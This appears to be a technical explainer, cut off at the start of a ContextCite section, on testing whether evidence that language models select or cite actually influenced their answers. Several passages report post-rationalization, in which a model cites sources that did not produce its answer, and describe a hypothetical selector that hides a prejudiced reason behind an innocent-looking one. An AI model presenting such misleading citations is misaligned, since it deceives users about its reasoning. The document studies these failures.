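# Sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests for the evidence that language models select

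## What an evidence selection claims and why it needs a test

A language model that answers a question from a set of documents can also mark the words, sentences or passages on which it supposedly based the answer. This marked text is an evidence selection, often called a "rationale" in the research literature. To test a selection, researchers edit the input and observe what happens to the answer. In a sufficiency test they keep only the selected evidence, and in a comprehensiveness test they remove it. Researchers developed these tests for text classifiers, such as programs that sort film reviews into positive and negative, and later applied them to the large generative models behind chatbots.

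A small invented example will serve throughout. The context, meaning the text that the model receives along with the question, has six sentences:

1. The Orrin Museum opened in 1931.
2. Lena Brandt designed the museum.
3. Brandt grew up in Trondheim.
4. She studied architecture in Edinburgh.
5. The museum owns a large collection of Norwegian paintings.
6. Admission is free on Sundays.

The model is asked in which country the architect of the Orrin Museum grew up. It answers "Norway" and selects sentences 2 and 3 as evidence.

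Sentence 2 identifies the architect and sentence 3 gives the town, so a reader who knows where Trondheim is can answer the question from those two sentences. A model that relied only on the word "Norwegian" in sentence 5 would also answer "Norway", and it could mark the same two sentences, making its output identical to that of a model that had used them.

### Forms of selection

The most familiar form is the citation that a model writes along with its answer. Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search component fetches passages and the model uses them to write an answer with source markers. The documentation for Anthropic's *Citations*, a feature of its Claude models, describes a system that splits documents into sentences and returns the passages that "support each claim". Even if these passages support the claims, they may not have influenced the answer.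 In *SelfCite*, Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025) used a similar format, in which every sentence of the context is numbered and the model writes the numbers of the cited sentences after each statement in its answer. The model therefore chooses the citations after it has written the statement. Other systems finish the whole answer and then run a separate search for sources. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call such citations unfaithful by design, because the search had no part in producing the answer.

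A second form instead extracts the evidence before there is an answer. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) took this approach in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*. One model learns the task from whole documents, but its only role is to score each word's importance. An extractor uses the scores to select a short snippet, such as the run of words with the highest total. A separate classifier, trained only on snippets, then gives the answer. In the museum example, the classifier would receive no context other than sentences 2 and 3.

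Selection-inference pipelines choose evidence step by step. In *Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022), a selection model receives the context and the question and picks a few statements. An inference model receives only those statements, without the question, and derives one new fact, which joins the context for the next round. In one puzzle, the selection model picked the statements that Emily is a wolf and that wolves are afraid of mice, and the inference model concluded that Emily is afraid of mice. When the selection model could write freely, it often made up facts, so Creswell and colleagues had it score the existing sentences and used the highest-scoring one. In the later *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, Creswell and Shanahan (2022) trained the selection model to output labels such as "sent 3", which the program replaces with the actual sentences.

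Finally, a model can name the words that mattered. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) uses an example paragraph in which Mary goes back to the office and John to the bathroom. The prompt tells the model to blank out the words it needs to answer "Where is Mary?", and the model blanks out both places. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes this style, redaction, from attribution, in which the model lists the important words. If the input consists of named features, such as a loan applicant's income and age, the model can list the important features instead.

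### Support, plausibility and faithfulness

Whether the evidence supports the answer depends only on the two pieces of text, so a reader can judge it without knowing anything about the model. Sentences 2 and 3, for example, support "Norway". *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) calls sources of this kind corroborative and notes that they would support the same answer equally well if another model had produced it. Even a careful check for support therefore cannot reveal anything specific to the model that gave the answer.

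*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) uses the term plausibility for how convincing evidence looks to people. Plausibility is surprisingly easy to achieve. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions and rated how much they trusted the answers, which came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got random links, drawn from other people's questions. Even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones did. Participants checked the citations on only about 10 percent of the answers that had any.

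The remaining question, faithfulness, is whether the evidence influenced the model. A faithful selection contains the text that shaped the answer, even if that text doesn't support the answer or convince anyone. If the word "Norwegian" produced the answer in the museum example, the faithful selection is sentence 5, which is poor evidence because a museum anywhere can own Norwegian paintings. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of attribution contributive and notes that it is useful when a model misreads a sentence and gives a wrong answer. Nothing in the context may support that answer, but a faithful selection identifies the sentence the model misread.

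The reverse case is harder to notice. Wallat and colleagues imagine a model that answers "Berlin" to a question about the capital of Germany and cites a document that states this. The citation is correct, but the model may have got the answer from its training data and then looked for a document that supported it. They call this post-rationalization.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, show how weakly a citation can depend on what its source says. Their model named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. They then added four words of the answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the Ledger passage was still available. Between 9 and 15 percent of cited claims moved in this way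 on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and 3 percent did on a fourth set based on web pages. Wallat and colleagues had reported up to 57 percent for a much larger model, Command R+, but they counted only the cases in which the original statement reappeared in the new answer.

These experiments show that a model sometimes attaches citations by matching words, but they don't show where the answer came from. The Ledger passage may well have contributed to the answer the first time. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked for the mechanism behind citing in a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. They ran the same question with a relevant and an irrelevant document, copied internal values from one run into the other, and measured whether the model became more or less likely to open a citation. This depended heavily on whether a name in the question also occurred in the document.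 The model's internal state at the point where it writes the answer was not among the strongest factors. So on short, single-fact questions, citing can happen alongside answering rather than as a result of it.

People cannot tell by inspection whether a selection is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who could would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because the highlights show which answers to trust, even though they have nothing to do with how the system reached those answers. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. A selection always leaves out some of what the model did, so it is more useful to ask how faithful it is, and for which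 tasks and inputs.

### Sufficient for whom?

Evidence can likewise be sufficient for a reader but not for a model, or the reverse. Sentences 2 and 3 are sufficient for a reader who knows some geography, but a particular model may fail to connect them or may decline to answer from so short a text. Sentence 5 alone may be enough to make the model answer "Norway", though no careful reader would accept it as sufficient.

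*Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020) describes an explanation that makes sense to people but is insufficient for a model. The explanation reads "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time", and the model must choose among "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion" without seeing the question. The writer of the explanation meant it to complement the question, so hiding the question changes the task. On the dataset that contains this example, models given both the original input and the explanation were 5 to 12 percent more accurate than models given only the explanation.

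### What a restricted input guarantees

Extracting the evidence first seems to solve the problem of faithfulness by design, because if the answering model receives only the snippet, its answer must rest on the snippet. Jain and colleagues call their pipeline faithful by construction for this reason. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) also regarded such pipelines as inherently faithful. Their benchmark, *ERASER*, consists of seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence, and they scored the pipelines' selections only for agreement with those markings.

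The guarantee holds, but it covers only which text was available. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple counterexample. A selector reads a whole review and reaches a verdict, then passes on the first word if the verdict is positive and the first two if it is negative. The second model can then be perfectly accurate by counting words. Readers can see everything the second model received, but this doesn't explain the verdict, because the selector made the decision. A selector could instead pass on the three most positive or most negative words to match its hidden verdict, and most people would find that selection reasonable.

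*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) tested whether real pipelines behave like this by training a separate classifier on the positions of the selected words, with the words themselves hidden. On film reviews, where guessing gives 50 percent accuracy, the classifier reached 69 percent for an older design that trains selector and predictor together, and 54 percent for the pipeline of Jain and colleagues. These results show that information leaks through the selection in a form readers are unlikely to look for, and that the leak was much smaller where the two parts were trained separately. As Jacovi and Goldberg note, they do not prove that the predictor used the positions.

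They also describe a selector that bases its decision on one part of the text but passes a different part to the predictor. In their invented review, the writer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting and is "disappointed" only that it is so short. A selector could reach a negative verdict because of the word "Iran" but pass on "disappointed". The predictor would reach the same verdict from that word, and a reader would see an innocent reason for the verdict instead of the prejudice behind it.

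Large language models add a more obvious gap, because the answering model can also use knowledge from its training. Sentences 2 and 3 never state that Trondheim is in Norway, so the model has to supply that. If the museum were famous, the model could supply the whole answer without using the selection. Creswell and Shanahan acknowledge that a model may answer from its weights (the numbers that store what it learned in training) and not from the context. Withholding the question from the inference model is a sensible defence, because it removes the easiest shortcut. But an inference model that receives sentences 2 and 3 can still write "Brandt grew up in Norway" without using sentence 2 and reach the right answer, so Creswell and colleagues' conclusion that their model "has to use what is selected" is too strong.

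### Testing by changing the input

Each of these cases lacks a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. If the selected sentences influenced the answer, changing them should change the model's behaviour. The museum example allows several of these counterfactual tests. Removing sentences 2 and 3 should take away the model's grounds for "Norway", but if it was relying on sentence 5, it will probably still give that answer. Given only sentences 2 and 3, it should still answer "Norway". If "Lyon" replaces "Trondheim", it should answer "France". DeYoung and colleagues turned the first two edits into scores, comprehensiveness for removing the evidence and sufficiency for keeping only the evidence.

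The result of an edited run is hard to interpret without an unedited run for comparison. In one variant of their experiment, Khan and Bhuyan planted words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. With nothing planted, the model cited that passage in 100 percent of cases, because they had chosen passages that the answer cited. With the words planted, it did so in 79 to 90 percent of cases, so that high rate alone does not show careless citation.

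Often an edit changes only the model's confidence, not its answer. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its confidence in "Norway" is the probability it gives to that answer, which can be high even if the answer is false. This probability might fall from 0.95 to 0.55 when sentences 2 and 3 are removed, while "Norway" remains the most likely answer.

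For longer answers the probability is the product of the probabilities of the tokens, each given the ones before it. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.36. A hundred tokens at 0.9 each give less than 0.00003, although the model was fairly sure at every step. Researchers therefore usually work with the logarithm of the probability, the log-probability, which turns the product into a sum. Differences between log-probabilities then measure ratios:

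log 0.8 − log 0.1 = log 8 ≈ 2.08

A fall in the answer's probability from 0.0008 to 0.0001 lowers its log-probability by 2.08, the same as a fall from 0.8 to 0.1, because the answer becomes eight times less likely in both cases. The plain difference in probability shrinks from 0.7 to 0.0007. Cohen-Wang and colleagues measure the importance of sources by the drop in log-probability. In one analysis, they count a source as relevant if removing it changes the probability of the response by a factor of at least two, and a factor of two is a shift of about 0.69 in log-probability.

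The edit itself can change these numbers. A model can behave erratically on inputs that are out of distribution, meaning unlike the text it was trained on. The museum context still reads normally without sentences 2 and 3, but if the edit leaves Mary going back to the "[REMOVED]", a model may lose confidence because the text is strange and not because it lacks the evidence. Zheng and colleagues raise this objection to a procedure that Jacovi and Goldberg had proposed, which runs the model on sentences with some of the words masked. They argue that the model's predictions on such inputs may be arbitrary.

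## How ERASER defines sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Researchers deleted evidence from texts to train classifiers before they did so to check explanations. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, used film reviews in which an annotator had highlighted the phrases that justified a positive or negative verdict, eight or nine per review on average. They made several "contrast examples" from each training review by deleting a different highlighted phrase for each. They then trained the classifier to be more confident about the original review than about its contrast examples. With 1,600 training reviews, this raised accuracy from 88.5 to 92.2 percent.

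Zaidan and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers on reviews without the highlighted phrases, and others on the phrases alone. Both did worse than classifiers trained on whole reviews, and those trained on the phrases alone did worst. So the phrases held much of the useful evidence, but the surrounding text mattered too. Deleting words was harmless here because the classifiers used only which words occurred in a review. Zaidan and colleagues expected trouble with models that use grammar, which might behave oddly on sentences with missing words, and suggested replacing each deleted word with a mask symbol.

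Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, stated the two requirements under their present names. In their system one model selects words from a text and a second model predicts the label from those words. If X is the text, Y the label, R the selection and Rᶜ the rest of the text, the requirements are:

sufficiency: p(Y | R) = p(Y | X)

comprehensiveness: H(Y | Rᶜ) ≥ H(Y | R) + h

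The first requirement means that the selection predicts the label as well as the whole text does. In the second, H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The label must be more uncertain given the leftover text than given the selection, by at least a fixed amount h. Yu and colleagues added a third requirement, compactness, which limits the number of selected words and the number of separate pieces. Without it, selecting the whole text would satisfy the first requirement.

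Yu and colleagues needed comprehensiveness to rule out selectors that encode the label in their choice of words, like the one Zheng and colleagues describe. Such a selection can be sufficient and very compact while leaving out the words that matter. They therefore trained a third model to predict the label from the unselected text, and trained the selector to make that model fail. In one beer review in their data, a reviewer complains of a cloudy, swamp-like drink. Without the third model, their system selected a full stop, "looks" and two instances of "no". With the third model, it selected "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing".

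These conditions concern how well models trained for the purpose can predict the correct label from a text. In ERASER, DeYoung and colleagues used the same two names for changes in one fixed model's confidence on one input, which are easier to measure.

### The two scores

Suppose that a model m assigns its highest probability to class j when it reads the full input x, and write m(x)ⱼ for that probability. Let r be the selected evidence and x∖r the input without it. DeYoung and colleagues define:

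comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x∖r)ⱼ

sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ

To apply this to the museum example, let the model choose from a list of countries. It gives "Norway" a probability of 0.90 with all six sentences, 0.35 without sentences 2 and 3, and 0.84 with only those two:

comprehensiveness = 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55

sufficiency = 0.90 − 0.84 = 0.06

A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means that removing the evidence lowered the model's confidence a lot. Sufficiency measures the drop in confidence when everything except the evidence is removed, so a lower score is better. The name "sufficiency" is unfortunate, since the score measures how far the evidence falls short of being sufficient.

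Both formulas measure the probability of the class that the model chose on the full input, even if that class is wrong or the model no longer prefers it after the edit, so the scores don't show whether the answer changed. If "Norway" has a probability of 0.35 after the edit, a model with two options has switched to the other one, but with five options "Norway" could still be the most likely answer. The formulas also need a single probability for the answer. A classifier outputs one directly, but for generated text researchers usually work with log-probabilities.

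Either score can be negative. If the model's confidence rose from 0.90 to 0.94 after sentences 2 and 3 were removed, comprehensiveness would be −0.04, which is odd if those sentences were the reason for the answer. A negative sufficiency score is easier to explain. If the model's confidence were 0.97 with only those two sentences, sufficiency would be −0.07, perhaps because the other four sentences were distracting or pointed to another country.

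Later papers disagree about whether higher or lower sufficiency scores are better, so a score of 0.9 can be very good in one paper and very bad in another. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), on hate speech detection, keeps ERASER's version, in which lower is better. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026), which compares explanations across languages, treats higher values as better. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) subtract the drop in confidence from 1, so ERASER's 0.06 becomes 0.94. They also count negative drops as zero, which keeps the score between 0 and 1 and made little practical difference in their data.

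### Averaging over several cut-offs

Many explanation methods give every token an importance score, so someone has to decide how many of the top tokens count as the selected evidence. DeYoung and colleagues first set the cut-off at the average length of the human-marked evidence in each dataset. Because any single cut-off is arbitrary, they also averaged sufficiency and comprehensiveness over five cut-offs, the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of tokens. They call the result the "area over the perturbation curve", or AOPC, after a similar measure for image classifiers.

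Suppose that the model's confidence starts at 0.90 and falls to 0.88, 0.80, 0.68, 0.50 and 0.34 as the five portions are removed. The drops are 0.02, 0.10, 0.22, 0.40 and 0.56. ERASER's formula also includes a step at which nothing has been removed, so there are six terms:

average comprehensiveness = (0 + 0.02 + 0.10 + 0.22 + 0.40 + 0.56) / 6 = 1.30 / 6 ≈ 0.22

Dividing by five would give 0.26. One of the six terms is always zero, so this model could not score above 0.75 even if its confidence fell to zero at the first deletion.

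DeYoung and colleagues say only that sufficiency is defined analogously, which leaves it somewhat unclear how to treat the extra term in the average. Suppose that keeping only the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of tokens gives drops of 0.45, 0.28, 0.15, 0.06 and 0.01. Read literally, the definition adds a sixth term for keeping no tokens, which is the drop for an empty input. If that drop is 0.60, the average is 1.55 / 6, or about 0.26. If the extra term is set to zero instead, the average is about 0.16, and if it is left out and the sum is divided by five, the average is 0.19.

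Software and later papers sometimes calculate scores with the same names differently. The code of ferret, a toolkit for testing explanations, leaves out the extra step and skips any cut-off that yields the same tokens as the one before. Skipping matters for short texts, where 1 and 5 percent may both be less than one token. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025) remove tokens one at a time until none are left and average over all the steps. They start with the most important token for comprehensiveness and the least important for sufficiency.

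### The benchmark and its results

The texts in ERASER's seven datasets differ greatly in length. They range from pairs of sentences in e-SNLI, which total about 16 tokens, to full articles about clinical trials in Evidence Inference, which average 4,761 tokens. The other five datasets cover film reviews, yes/no questions, reading comprehension, commonsense questions and, in FEVER, claims that a model must judge as supported or refuted by a text from Wikipedia.

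The human markings often covered only enough evidence to justify the answer, so DeYoung and colleagues paid annotators to mark all the evidence in some of the documents. In the film reviews used for validation, the marked share of the text rose from about 7 percent to 19 percent. The evidence a person marks can therefore be sufficient even when it omits more than half of the text that supports the answer.

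ERASER used the faithfulness scores to compare ways of ranking tokens within the same classifier. Attention ranks tokens by the weights the network uses to combine information from them, and gradients rank them by how strongly a tiny change to each token would affect the output. LIME deletes many random combinations of words, records the model's predictions and fits a simple model to them. The baseline was a random ranking, averaged over ten runs. The table gives the averaged scores for two of the datasets.

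| Ranking | FEVER: comprehensiveness (higher is better) | FEVER: sufficiency (lower is better) | Film reviews: comprehensiveness | Film reviews: sufficiency |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LIME | 0.212 | 0.014 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Gradients | 0.059 | 0.136 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| Attention | 0.037 | 0.122 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Random | 0.034 | 0.122 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

On FEVER, attention scored about the same as random tokens, with comprehensiveness of 0.037 against 0.034 and identical sufficiency. Attention clearly beat the random ranking on film reviews, so the FEVER result does not hold for every dataset. Scores need to be compared with the random baseline because deleting arbitrary text also lowers a model's confidence. *ICE* (2026) found the same problem in ten frontier models.

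LIME did best on both datasets, but it had an advantage because it finds important words by deleting words and checking how the prediction changes, which is almost exactly what the test does. Edin and colleagues mention a more general form of this criticism, that such scores may measure how similar two methods are rather than how faithful either one is.

The contrast between convincing and influential evidence was sharpest on Evidence Inference. Attention agreed with the human markings far better than a random ranking did (0.506 against 0.014, on a scale from 0 to 1), but its comprehensiveness was −0.002, about the same as for random tokens. However, the classifier performed poorly on this task, and DeYoung and colleagues found that weak models generally showed little difference between rankings.

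All these figures are for methods that rank tokens in a model that reads the whole text, because DeYoung and colleagues exempted select-then-predict models as faithful by construction. They offered the scores as a simple first version and called the best way to measure faithfulness an open question.

### Redundant and joint evidence

Two small artificial cases make it easier to see what the scores reward. Both use a text with two relevant sentences, A and B, and several irrelevant ones. The model's confidence is 0.90 when it has enough evidence and 0.30 when it doesn't. Either A or B alone is enough in the redundant case, while the model needs both in the joint case.

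| Selection | Redundant: comprehensiveness | Redundant: sufficiency | Joint: comprehensiveness | Joint: sufficiency |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A only | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| A and B | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| The whole text | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| An irrelevant sentence | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |

When the evidence is redundant, selecting only A gives perfect sufficiency and zero comprehensiveness. The zero means that the model could reach the same confidence without A, but it doesn't prove that the model ignored A. An irrelevant sentence also gets zero comprehensiveness. When both sentences are needed, selecting only A gives the highest comprehensiveness in the table, even though half the evidence is missing. The sufficiency score shows that something is missing in this case, while in the redundant case the comprehensiveness score shows that the selection left out an alternative.

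In the museum text, sentences 2 and 3 are needed together, because sentence 2 gives the architect's name and sentence 3 gives the place where she grew up. Adding a seventh sentence, "The museum's architect spent her childhood in Norway", would make the pair redundant. Comprehensiveness for sentences 2 and 3 could then fall from 0.55 to almost zero, even if the model still used them whenever it answered.

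Edin and colleagues used similar cases to show that a model's structure limits the scores that any explanation can achieve. One of their toy models has four inputs. It adds 0.7 if the first or second is present and 0.3 if the third or fourth is present, so the full output is 1. The best order removes the first two inputs first. The output is then below its full value by 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 1 after each removal, an average drop of 0.60. If the model instead adds each amount only when both inputs in the pair are present, the best order gives drops of 0.7, 1, 1 and 1, an average of 0.925.

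The same happens in simpler models that add up their inputs. Edin and colleagues used a perfectly correct ranking of the inputs for two such models. Comprehensiveness was 0.90 for the model that relied mainly on a single input and 0.75 for the one that spread its reliance more evenly. For real classifiers on short restaurant and shop reviews, the upper limit on comprehensiveness averaged around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. A score of 0.25 would therefore be near the maximum for the first and mediocre for the second.

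They proposed rescaling each score relative to the lowest and highest values possible for that model and input. This often changed which model scored as more faithful, but mostly preserved the ranking of explanation methods within one model. ERASER compares LIME with attention within one model, so rescaling is less likely to change that result.

### Removing a set or its members

The comprehensiveness test removes the whole selection at once. A necessity test removes one piece and keeps the rest, although many papers also use "necessity" to mean comprehensiveness. The toy cases show how the two tests can differ. With redundant evidence, removing A or B alone changes nothing, but removing both lowers the predicted probability by 0.60. With joint evidence, removing A, B or both lowers it by 0.60, so the two separate effects add up to twice the combined effect.

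*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) constructs a more surprising case, a model with four features and a score of 20 when all are present. Removing each feature alone lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. Removing the third and fourth together lowers it by 19, even though their separate effects add up to only 3. Someone who chose the two most important features by their separate effects would pick the first two and miss this pair.

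The natural choice, the first two features, is the worst on both measures of the three pairs that Shanklin and colleagues compare. Removing those two features lowers the score by 14, and keeping only them lowers it by 19. The corresponding drops are 15 and 13 for the second and third features, and 19 and 14 for the third and fourth. The last pair therefore ranks best on comprehensiveness and the middle pair on sufficiency. The example is artificial, but its score never rises when a feature is removed, so the disagreement does not depend on erratic behaviour by the model.

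A recent medical system showed a similar gap on real data. *Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records* (Palacios, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested Cedar, a pipeline in which a language model predicts complications of diabetes in children and cites values from their records. Masking single citations had little effect, with average "comprehensiveness" of 0.08 for type 2 diabetes and 0.05 for type 1. Masking the top ten citations together changed the prediction by 0.32 on average, compared with 0.065 for ten randomly chosen values.

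Palacios and colleagues conclude that the predictions rely on many clues that support one another. The comparison with random values makes this plausible and rules out the idea that the citations had no bearing on the predictions. A reader who saw only the 0.08 and mistook it for ERASER's comprehensiveness would have concluded the opposite. Sufficiency was 0.95, on a scale where higher is better, but the model still had a good deal of information when it saw only the cited evidence, because the audit covered 2,050 citations in 70 type 2 records, about 29 per record.

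The one-at-a-time test is the right one when every piece of evidence should be necessary. In *CoverSynth*, Sharma, Shanker and colleagues (2026) generate questions for testing search systems and want each question to require all of its marked evidence. They remove one piece at a time and count how often a model then answers incorrectly. Redundancy is a defect here because a search system could miss a marked passage and still have enough to answer. They also measure sufficiency by accuracy, the share of questions the model answers correctly from the marked evidence alone, so their figures are not comparable with differences in confidence.

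### Why the size of the selection matters

In both toy cases the whole text scored as well as the exact pair A and B. Sufficiency is 0 because keeping everything changes nothing, and removing everything lowers the model's probability by as much as removing the evidence does. Similarly, a selection of five museum sentences might score 0.58 on comprehensiveness and 0.01 on sufficiency, both better than the 0.55 and 0.06 for sentences 2 and 3, while explaining much less. The scores mean little without the size of the selection, such as "two of six sentences" or "12 percent of tokens".

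ERASER's fixed percentages make rankings comparable within a dataset, but they fit some datasets better than others. People marked about 27 percent of the text in e-SNLI and 1.3 percent in Evidence Inference. At the largest cut-off, 50 percent, the test removes or keeps nearly 2,400 tokens of an average Evidence Inference article, about 40 times the roughly 60 tokens that people marked.

### Human-marked evidence and normalisation

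Carton and colleagues ran these tests on evidence marked by people, using six datasets, four of them from ERASER, and several kinds of classifier. It often scored poorly. With RoBERTa, the most accurate model, comprehensiveness was between 0.3 and 0.5. Sufficiency was worse for RoBERTa than for much simpler classifiers on five of the six datasets, so a more accurate model could make the same evidence look less faithful.

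Some of the failures match the toy cases. In a FEVER example about the release date of the album *No Way Out*, the annotator had left out the album's title, and the marked text alone was almost useless to the model. In an abusive Wikipedia comment, the annotator had marked one insult and missed another. The first insult was fully sufficient, but its comprehensiveness was only 0.001 because the model could still identify the comment as abusive from the second. In other cases the marked words were reasonable, but the model had not learned to use them. A low score for human evidence can therefore result from what the annotator marked or from what the model learned to use.

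A model can also favour one answer when its input is empty. Carton and colleagues found an extreme case with a model that detected personal attacks in the Wikipedia comments. The annotators had nothing to mark in harmless comments, so the evidence for these was usually empty. The model also predicted "no attack" for an empty input, and the empty evidence scored 0.971 on their sufficiency scale, where 1 is perfect.

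Their remedy is to compare each drop in confidence with the drop to an empty input, which they call the null difference. This is a no-context baseline applied to the scores. If n is the null difference, s the drop when only the evidence remains and c the drop when the evidence is removed, their formulas reduce to:

normalised sufficiency = 1 − s / n

normalised comprehensiveness = c / n

Both normalised scores run from 0 to 1, with higher values better, and Carton and colleagues clip values outside that range. In the museum example, if the model gives "Norway" a probability of 0.30 without any context, n is 0.60. Normalised sufficiency is then 1 − 0.06 / 0.60 = 0.90, and normalised comprehensiveness is 0.55 / 0.60 ≈ 0.92. If the museum were famous and the model gave "Norway" 0.80 without any context, n would be only 0.10, and the same drop of 0.06 would result in a normalised sufficiency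 of 0.40.

The second case also shows that normalisation can be unreliable when a model is nearly as confident without the context as with it, because the divisor is then tiny and small fluctuations can dominate the result. The comprehensiveness ratio would be 5.5, which the cut-off reduces to a perfect 1. Still, normalisation corrected the misleading result for harmless comments, whose evidence was barely more informative than no text at all. Researchers continue to use it, for instance in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), which examines predictions about cases at the European Court of Human Rights.

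Normalised scores still measure the model's confidence, which can change differently from its accuracy. On MultiRC, ERASER's reading comprehension dataset, the model became more accurate when it saw only the human-marked evidence, although its unnormalised sufficiency was just 0.85. On e-SNLI, where sufficiency was 0.77, accuracy fell. The unfamiliar format caused part of that fall, since a model trained only on marked evidence did significantly better on such input than one trained on full texts. The scores also kept changing during training after accuracy had settled, so a small difference between two methods may depend on when training stopped.

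To find out why evidence scored as it did, Carton and colleagues randomly deleted more and more tokens from the human selections and recalculated both normalised scores at each step. If sufficiency falls slowly and comprehensiveness quickly, the selection is redundant, because the remaining tokens are enough for the answer and so are the deleted ones, which now count as part of the rest of the text. If sufficiency falls quickly and comprehensiveness slowly, the tokens work only in combination. If both fall slowly, much of the selection is irrelevant. Evidence in the film reviews and the Wikipedia comments was mostly redundant. In MultiRC, where each question requires several sentences, the evidence worked mainly in combination.

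## Scoring the evidence behind generated text

ERASER's scores are based on the probability of one label from a short list, but a generative model has no such list. Asked about the museum's architect, it might write "Norway", "She grew up in Norway" or a paragraph about Lena Brandt, and each wording is a separate sequence of tokens with its own probability. Researchers must therefore decide what counts as the same answer before they can measure whether an edit changed it.

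### Keeping the old answer or writing a new one

One option is to keep the original answer and measure its probability under the edited context. The researcher gives the model the edited context, the question and the original answer, then records the probability the model assigns to each token in that answer. The other option is to have the model write a new answer from the edited context and compare it with the original.

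In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) scored both the fixed answer, by its average log-probability per token, and new answers, by several measures of similarity. One of these measures, BERTScore, pairs up the tokens of two texts by meaning and scores how well they match. Another uses a separate model to test whether one answer implies the other.

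Scoring a fixed answer takes little compute, because the model can process all its tokens in one pass instead of generating them one by one. In *The Laws of Context Allocation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this method to find out which retrieved documents a model relies on, removing one document at a time and recording how far the log-probability of the original response fell. Simple measures of similarity between question and document did almost perfectly when the irrelevant documents were about other topics. When the irrelevant documents came from the same search but didn't contain the answer, those measures fell to chance, while the performance of the fixed-answer score hardly changed.

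The main weakness of scoring a fixed answer is that its probability depends on the exact wording. Suppose the model gives "Norway" a probability of 0.90 and "In Norway" 0.05, and an unimportant edit changes these to 0.40 and 0.55. The log-probability of the original answer falls by 0.81, although the combined probability of the two answers is still 0.95. The score also can't show what the model would write instead. After a large drop, the most likely output could be "Sweden" or a statement that the text doesn't contain the answer.

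Answer length also affects the score, because the log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, and a small drop on every token adds up to a large drop in a long answer. Monteiro Paes and colleagues averaged over the tokens to avoid this, but an average can hide an effect confined to one word. If only the token "Norway" in a 20-token answer depends on the evidence, and its probability falls from 0.90 to 0.10, the total drop in log-probability is 2.20 and the average drop is 0.11. Some of the papers below use totals and others use averages, so their figures are not comparable.

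Comparing newly written answers avoids depending on one exact wording, but the result then depends on the similarity measure. "She grew up in Norway" and "She grew up in Sweden" share four of their five words, so a general measure may rate them as similar. A new answer can also look different just because it is longer.

Chatbots usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can produce different answers without any edit. To measure an edit's effect, a researcher needs several answers from the unedited context for comparison. Always choosing the most likely token removes the randomness, but if two openings are almost equally likely, a tiny shift in their probabilities can still change everything that follows.

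*Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (Pan, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) reports both kinds of score, and its random baseline suggests how large these side effects can be. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document, removing one random sentence lowered the log-probability of Llama-3.1-8B's original answer by only 0.024 per token. Yet the answer generated without that sentence had an average BERTScore of 0.80 against the original, where identical texts score 1. Since the removal barely changed the original answer's probability, much of the gap in BERTScore probably comes from changes of wording.

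Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that log-probabilities ranked the parts of a text differently from the similarity measures, though BERTScore came closest. The log-probability rankings performed well on all three measures used to judge them, so they recommend log-probabilities where available. In their survey, however, 88 practitioners found the explanations based on BERTScore more faithful, which is evidence only that those explanations are plausible. The models were small by current standards, and the one in the survey had 306 million parameters.

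Some commercial services return only text. Others also return probabilities for a few of the most likely tokens, but these may not be enough. Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out that an edit can make the original answer so improbable that its tokens drop off the list. Tests of models behind these services therefore often have to work from the written answers alone.

### ContextCite

The simplest way to find the evidence behind a written answer is to remove each sentence in turn. This takes one run of the model per sentence, and it misses redundant evidence. The method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, ContextCite, removes many sentences at once and works out their separate effects afterwards:

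1. Split the context into sentences and choose a statement from the model's answer.
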